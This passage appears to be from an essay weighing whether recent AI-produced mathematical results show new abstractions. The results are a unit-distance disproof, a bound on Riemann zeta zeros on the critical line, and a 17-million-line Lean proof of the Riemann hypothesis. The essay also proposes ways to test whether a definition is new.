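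Erdős had used a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, moving three points across and four up covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting mirror images, and moves straight along a row or column, there are 12 steps of length 1 from each point (ignoring the edges). Finer grids have more:

| Spacing of the grid | Points per unit square | Steps of length 1 from each point |
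|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/5 | 25 | 12 |
| 1/65 | 4,225 | 36 |
| 1/1,105 | 1,221,025 | 108 |

Each row after the first uses one more prime (5, then 13, then 17), which triples the number of steps and multiplies the number of points by the square of that prime. Because the primes keep getting larger, the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points, so Erdős's grid does not contradict his conjecture.

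The primes matter because of how they factorise. If we write points as complex numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives the step described above, (3 + 4i)/5. In larger number systems, one ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors, and each pair adds more choices. Erdős in effect kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model's construction keeps the primes fixed and uses number systems of higher and higher degree (roughly, more dimensions).

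With the primes fixed, each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by about the same factor, and the number of steps from each point by another. If these factors were 1,000 and 2, *f* dimensions would give *n* = 1,000^*f* points with 2^*f* steps each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have about *n*^0.1 steps, which is a fixed power of *n* and contradicts the conjecture. The actual exponent is far smaller, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in an example that Alon and colleagues work out. The construction returns to the plane by keeping only one complex coordinate of each point. The steps still have length 1 there because they have length 1 in every coordinate.

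The argument would fail if the number systems became too complicated as their degree grew. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of them that stay simple enough, and later researchers used such sequences for error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Alon and colleagues also trace other parts of the argument to published work, but they consider it new to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

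Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that experts could miss this because, in any one number system of the right kind, the natural version of Erdős's construction only reproduces his old bound, so they would see no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it daunting because there are many ways to set it up and it often doesn't work. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise would have found the construction if it had looked, but nobody had a reason to assemble one.

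Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. In simplified form, the difficulty is

2^*k* + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possible ones. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, though it was worth more here because most experts believed the conjecture. Another useful hint, which Sawin supplied, is to try number systems of increasing degree with prime factors of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need a much longer one, because it used several surprising ideas.

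A later experiment fits this guess. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, a model already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. These hints were small but not negligible. If the person choosing the idea knew which one would work, picking it out of eight would add three bits of information.

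The result supports Epoch's judgement, since experts could match most of its parts to earlier work. But Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, considers the central idea original and ingenious, even though number theorists in some fields are used to fixing the primes and varying the number system. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because it is easier to imagine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions are harder to attribute to luck and trial and error.

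### From 41.6% to 67.2% of the zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the remaining zeros lie on this line. An unreleased version of Claude then raised the figure to 67.2%.

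The earlier records all used a method that Norman Levinson introduced in 1974. As Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, explains, the new proof instead adapts an argument by Hugh Montgomery from 1973. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning that they occur only once. If a zero occurs *m* times, then 2*m* − *m*² is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double one and negative for any other. Adding this up over the different zeros can't give more than the number of simple ones. If there are *N* zeros, counting repeats, the first part adds up to 2*N*. Montgomery used prime numbers to show that the *m*² terms add up to at most about 4*N*/3, so

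simple zeros ≥ 2*N* − (4/3)*N* = (2/3)*N*.

He got the bound on *m*² from a larger sum over all pairs of zeros. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, no pair contributes a negative amount, so he could discard the pairs of different zeros and keep the rest. If some zeros lie off the critical line, some pairs may contribute negative amounts, and the bound may fail when those pairs are discarded.

Other mathematicians had already removed part of this difficulty. Anthropic credits a paper by Aryan and a series by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, which made Montgomery's techniques work without the hypothesis. It also credits a 2000 paper in which Enrico Bombieri linked zeros off the line to the negative part of a quadratic form. A way to handle the pairs with negative contributions was still missing.

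Claude's proof treats the zeros together, in one large matrix, instead of pair by pair. A zero on the line contributes one positive direction to the matrix, while two mirror-image zeros off the line together contribute one positive and one negative direction. A matrix inequality then replaces the inequality 2*m* − *m*² ≤ 1 that Montgomery used, and gives the same two thirds without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. A better choice of test functions raises this to 67.25%. The proof of the matrix inequality uses von Neumann's trace inequality, from the 1930s, and the count of directions uses Sylvester's law of inertia, from the nineteenth century. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple*, checked the argument and took responsibility for it.

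Claude found this result while attempting the Riemann hypothesis itself, at the request of Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose part was mostly encouragement, asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. One copy was trying to limit the number of negative directions. That turned out to be useless, but the copy noticed that counting positive directions instead would show that at least half of the zeros are on the line. Another copy then found the inequality that gives two thirds.

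James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). This is compatible with Epoch's judgement if combining known tools in a new way counts as a new idea. Whether the idea is useful beyond the proof that introduced it is a separate question.

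Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see, and replaced the whole matrix construction with one inequality about functions. His version also proves that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both, a result that was not in Claude's paper. In October *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raised that figure to more than 88.88%, and *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites several other attempts to build on the result within weeks. So mathematicians did reuse the idea, but Lamzouri did not need the matrix, which had looked like the new part.

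Claude's paper also shows that this kind of information cannot be used to prove that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple. Maynard saw no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis with such methods, and Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof either.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions. He published the proof only in Lean, choosing not to release a prose version that ran past 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the Lean proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and that both Lean and an independently written checker accepted it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026)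 reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code, and no comments.

The proof is based on a method Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler version of the problem, about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. For a given degree, the more often each root repeats, the fewer solutions there can be. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions.

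For ordinary whole numbers, it isn't obvious what a repeated root would be. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The unusual part is the chain's length, which grows like the square root of the range of primes under study, so primes up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. The new step in the unit distance proof was also to let a quantity that people usually keep fixed grow without limit.

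Alpöge's contribution was also substantial. He had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he chose the setting in which to try something similar for the primes. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Still, because of his contribution, we can't treat the proof as a test of what Claude could have done alone.

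*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. The estimate uses theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, all of which already existed.

People have quickly shortened the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 300,000 lines and a compact one with about 76,000. Human explanations are further behind. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out the hard bound. Any new ideas would therefore most likely be in the part of the proof that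 has been explained least.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formal proof, said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Thomas Bloom said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did. Many mathematicians are interested in an explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

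### A map of the proof

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure how widely the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on existing mathematics. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields. He then sorted the files from the Lean versions of five proofs into these fields, using the names of the files and of the results in them. Work with AI produced two of the proofs, those of the Riemann hypothesis and of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

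The Riemann proof scored highest on both of Zador's measures. Its steps come from 12 fields, and in 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps are from different fields. Zador compares this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further through the possible moves than a person could. A proof is also a path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and a model that has learned from the literature of every field can search across all of them.

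He acknowledges that he is not a mathematician, that a program did all the sorting, and that the sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the other three. The map is also limited as a way to look for new theory. Its 35 fields come from existing papers, so a step that introduced an entirely new concept would still be placed in one of them. Even if the map shows that a proof is broad, the proof may therefore contain unfamiliar ideas. The map's numbers may also depend on how someone wrote the proof in Lean, and the 76,000-line version might give different results from the original.

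The comparison with chess has a similar weakness. Deep Blue had a complete list of legal moves and examined around 200 million positions a second. A mathematician can add to the possible moves by defining something new, like the colour tally on the chessboard with missing corners. Claude's search was also small, at least for the zeros of the zeta function. Claude wrote 31 million tokens in total and covered 650 ideas in the first session. By Gowers's measure, 650 blind guesses could replace only about nine bits of hints, because 2⁹ is 512. If the proof needed more than nine bits, Claude must have been good at choosing which ideas to try.

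### Old tools or unnoticed ideas?

There is still a strong case that the models are searching over known tools. In all three results, experts can name the older methods, and the proofs are new in how they combine or extend them. According to Zador, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. So far, the proof looks more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics.

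But anyone who attempts a long list of open problems will first solve the ones within reach of existing methods, so these results are not a random sample. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it attempted for its October release. Daniel Litt, commenting on the unit distance proof, says that well-known open problems rarely turn out to have clever solutions that need no new theory, though he suspects we are about to find more of them. The lack of new theory in the solved problems is therefore weak evidence that models can't create it. The failures would be more informative, but we don't know which of those problems need new theory.

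Some of the proofs may also contain new ideas that nobody has recognised yet. Mathematicians usually notice a new concept because its author names it, explains it and uses it again. An uncommented Lean file may define such a concept under a meaningless name. Tao (2026) adds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries past, or even obscures, the most novel ones. Lamzouri had the same trouble with the paper on zeta zeros, although it was short and in ordinary prose.

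The length of the Riemann proof is not a reason to expect many hidden ideas, though, because almost all of its lines were unnecessary. Sernau's compact version has less than half a percent of the original lines. If the proof does contain a new concept, it should be easier to find in the compact version. Until someone has explained the hard estimate, Epoch's statement is a reasonable guess about this proof but not an established fact.

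### Were theorems ever the right measure?

Some mathematicians think that a list of solved problems is the wrong place to look for abstraction. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) gives an example from his work on Garside theory, a branch of algebra. He considers one of his theorems his second-best result, though it took only a few pages to prove and he knew at once that it was true. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted his definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book. Bessis also used one of them to solve a classical problem, and this solution made his reputation.

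On this view, theorems were a convenient sign of good ideas because proving them usually required developing those ideas. Tao makes a similar argument about the goals of mathematics in general. Solving a hard problem used to bring new techniques, trained students and textbooks, so mathematicians could measure progress by the number of solved problems. If AI companies pursue that number for its own sake, it may rise without bringing these other benefits. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so dominant only because it was the one practical way to check intuitions on a large scale.

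Tao therefore wants mathematicians to value the work that comes after someone finds a proof. Others have to verify it, explain it, absorb it into their own work and eventually rewrite it for textbooks. The last stage, which he calls canonicalization, replaces the first proof of a result with the right one and connects the result to related ones. He considers this the most valuable stage and the one AI can speed up least. He also points out that models depend on it, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had already put into this form.

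De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, because its special value is that we can check it ourselves instead of trusting someone. A formal proof that nobody can follow gives certainty, but people can't check it for themselves. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but point out that mathematicians have developed ways of working together to find and repair them.

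These are good reasons to want a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but we can't judge from readability whether Claude used a new abstraction to find its proof, because a proof can contain a powerful concept that nobody has understood yet or be clear while using only old ones. Zador's version of the argument is more relevant. He thinks we feel we understand a theory when it is compact enough to run in our heads. A good abstraction makes an argument compact, so if someone finds a short explanation of the hard estimate, we can ask whether its key concept was already in the Lean code or came from the person who shortened it.

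Bessis's essay appeared in April, before any of these three results, and Tao quotes William Thurston making the same point in 1994, so it would be unfair to say that critics changed their standard in response to the results. But anyone who now says that theorems don't count should also say what a model would have to produce instead.

### How to recognise a new abstraction

A new definition would be good evidence if it did not appear in the earlier literature, made proofs shorter, and was useful to other people for problems it was not designed for.

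Searching the literature for a concept's name isn't enough to establish that it is new. Wood notes that the AI's paper on unit distances did not cite closely related work, so a missing reference doesn't mean that an idea is new. Two definitions can also look different but mean the same thing. Lean could help here, because a program can try to prove that a new definition is equivalent to one already in Mathlib or another library. A proof would show that the concept is old, but if the program doesn't find one, experts in the relevant fields should still check, since most of mathematics is not in Lean yet.

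We could measure how much a definition shortens a proof by replacing every use of it with its full content and comparing the lengths. But an ordinary abbreviation would also score well on this measure. Naming a 50-line block that occurs 200 times cuts 10,000 lines to about 250 without adding a new idea. A definition is more impressive if it changes how quickly proofs grow with the size of the problem, as the colour tally does for the chessboard. A better proof without the definition may still exist, so the comparison should include the best attempts to avoid it, as Lamzouri avoided Claude's matrix.

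Reuse takes longer to judge. The best candidate so far is the approach behind the result on zeta zeros, but people have mainly used it to prove more about zeta zeros. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method behind the Riemann proof to families of number systems, assuming three published theorems, but this is still the same kind of problem. Sawin considered two natural extensions of the unit distance construction, to a related problem about distances and to three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. None of these ideas is more than seven months old, and a definition can take years to spread.

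If a definition did pass, we would still need to know who or what came up with it. For Alpöge's proof, we would have to go through the record of his work with Claude. Researchers could also give a model all the earlier papers and tools but not the definition, and see whether it ever produces an equivalent one. They could then give the definition to a second copy with the same budget, to check whether it was what the first one lacked. The Intrinsic Perspective asks companies to run older models on their new discoveries, which would be a useful addition to this experiment. If an older model could also produce the definition with a little encouragement, the ability would be real but would have existed before the newer model.
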